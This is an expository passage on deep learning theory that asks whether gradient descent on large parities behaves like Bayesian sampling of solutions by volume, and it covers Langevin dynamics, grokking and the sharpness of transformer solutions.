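Gradient training and sampling solutions by volume differ for large parities when data are plentiful but finite. A network with one hidden layer of about 16 ReLU units can compute the parity of a hidden set of 15 bits out of 30, so Madhow and Wang's theorem covers this case. The theorem's constant grows in proportion to the number of inputs, which makes the number of examples needed about $n\,k\,r\,\ell$, up to constants and logarithms. This number is polynomial and, for very wide networks, smaller than the number of weights. A random network that fits that many examples would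 therefore compute the parity on most new inputs, even if the architecture could have memorized the sample.

Gradient descent on ordinary networks makes no progress at about this size, even with fresh examples. Guess and Check would succeed in principle but would take too long to run. A random network has about a 50% chance of matching each label of a large parity, independently of the others, so fitting just 60 labels takes around $2^{60}$, or $10^{18}$, draws.

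One could still try to attribute the failure to the parity's tiny share of parameter space. Input positions are interchangeable in a fully connected network, so for each of the 155 million sets of 15 bits, the networks that compute its parity occupy the same volume. That volume is at most one part in 155 million of the whole space.

Training can be fast even when solutions occupy a small share of weight space. Gradient descent finds sparse parities far faster than a random search could, and it learns the parity of all the bits from starting weights of ±1 but not from Gaussian ones. The gradient signal, rather than the volume of solutions, explains these differences.

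Volume may be a better guide to where a long training run ends than to what it finds first. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares grokking to a liquid that cools too fast and freezes into a disordered glass. Gradient-based training can trap a network in a solution that does not generalize, even though generalizing solutions occupy much more volume. An optimizer based on the Wang–Landau method removed the delay before generalization. In such a case, the path that training takes explains why it does not find a generalizing solution first.

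### SGD and Bayesian sampling

A stronger claim than the volume hypothesis is that SGD behaves approximately like Bayesian sampling. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over weights, $p_0(w)$, and increases the probability of weights that fit the data. A common version is the Boltzmann distribution,

$$p(w) \;\propto\; p_0(w)\,e^{-\beta m L(w)},$$

where $L$ is the average training loss and $\beta$ sets how strongly the data count. For large $\beta$, this is a draw from the best-fitting weights in proportion to their prior volume. According to Peleg and Hein, an earlier argument that SGD approximates such a sampler relied on networks of infinite width, so it doesn't apply to practical ones.

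Parities over random subsets are a counterexample to the idea that gradient training acts like sampling solutions by volume. Suppose the networks that compute the correct parity have total prior probability $p$. A typical wrong network fits $m$ examples with probability about $2^{-m}$, so the correct networks hold most of the posterior probability once $m$ is well above $\log_2(1/p)$. If $p$ is $2^{-1000}$, a few thousand examples are enough. An ideal Bayesian sampler would then return the parity, while SGD on an ordinary network of this kind stays at chance accuracy.

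The argument does not depend on unproven assumptions such as P ≠ NP. Complexity theory already suggests that no efficient method can sample the Bayesian answer for every problem, but Gaussian elimination solves parity quickly. SGD has no way to build the parity solution in steps, because no partial solution reduces the loss.

How much this matters for practical training is uncertain. For small-batch SGD on ordinary networks, the failure has been observed but not proved. It is also unclear whether language or images contain anything like a parity over many bits. If they do, a model might learn it through easier intermediate tasks, as in a curriculum, and end up with a method that works but is more complicated than the one a Bayesian sampler would probably produce. Those intermediate skills might also be useful for other tasks, in which case the Bayesian solution would include them too.

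The counterexample also concerns the whole parameter space. SGD and Bayesian sampling may still give nearly the same answer within a single low-loss region, or for a simple circuit that training can easily find.

### Adding noise until volume matters

Langevin dynamics connects gradient training with sampling by volume. It adds Gaussian noise to every gradient step, so the weights keep moving even where the gradient is zero. If it runs long enough, the probability of finding the weights in a region depends only on the region's loss and volume, as in the Boltzmann distribution.

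In 2023, Suzuki and colleagues analysed a version of this method for sparse parities, in which a very wide two-layer network settles into a balance between low loss and widely spread weights. It is the noisy method in Kou and colleagues' comparison. At equilibrium, it uses data almost as efficiently as a volume argument would suggest, but the bound on the time to reach equilibrium is exponential, so the analysis doesn't guarantee a practical running time.

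This fits with Abbe and Sandon's result that noisy gradient descent cannot learn random parities in polynomially many steps. Their theorem limits how much information about the parity the weights can contain before equilibrium, while Suzuki and colleagues describe the weights at equilibrium.

### Sharp solutions in transformers

The shape of the loss landscape may itself make long parities hard for transformers to learn. Hahn and Rofin proved in 2024 that transformers whose output is sensitive to many parts of a long input occupy isolated points in parameter space, where small changes to the weights stop them from computing the same function. The parity of all the bits is as sensitive as a function can be, because flipping any bit changes the answer.

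As a rough illustration, if attention spreads evenly over 100 bits, flipping one bit changes the average by only 0.02, but the output has to change by 2. Later layers must amplify the difference a hundredfold, which also amplifies errors in the weights. Longer inputs require even more amplification.

This is close to a volume explanation, since a solution that keeps working only under tiny changes to the weights has little volume around it. It predicts that transformers tend to learn less sensitive functions when several fit the data, which matches the bias toward low-degree rules that Abbe and colleagues observed. It also helps explain why writing out intermediate steps makes parities easier to learn, because each step then depends on only two earlier entries.

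The sharpness of a solution describes the loss landscape near it and does not measure the gradient signal where training starts. A sparse parity over three bits has low sensitivity however many irrelevant bits the input contains, so Hahn and Rofin's result does not imply that it is isolated. The time to find those three bits still grows with the input length $n$, because the initial gradient becomes weaker.
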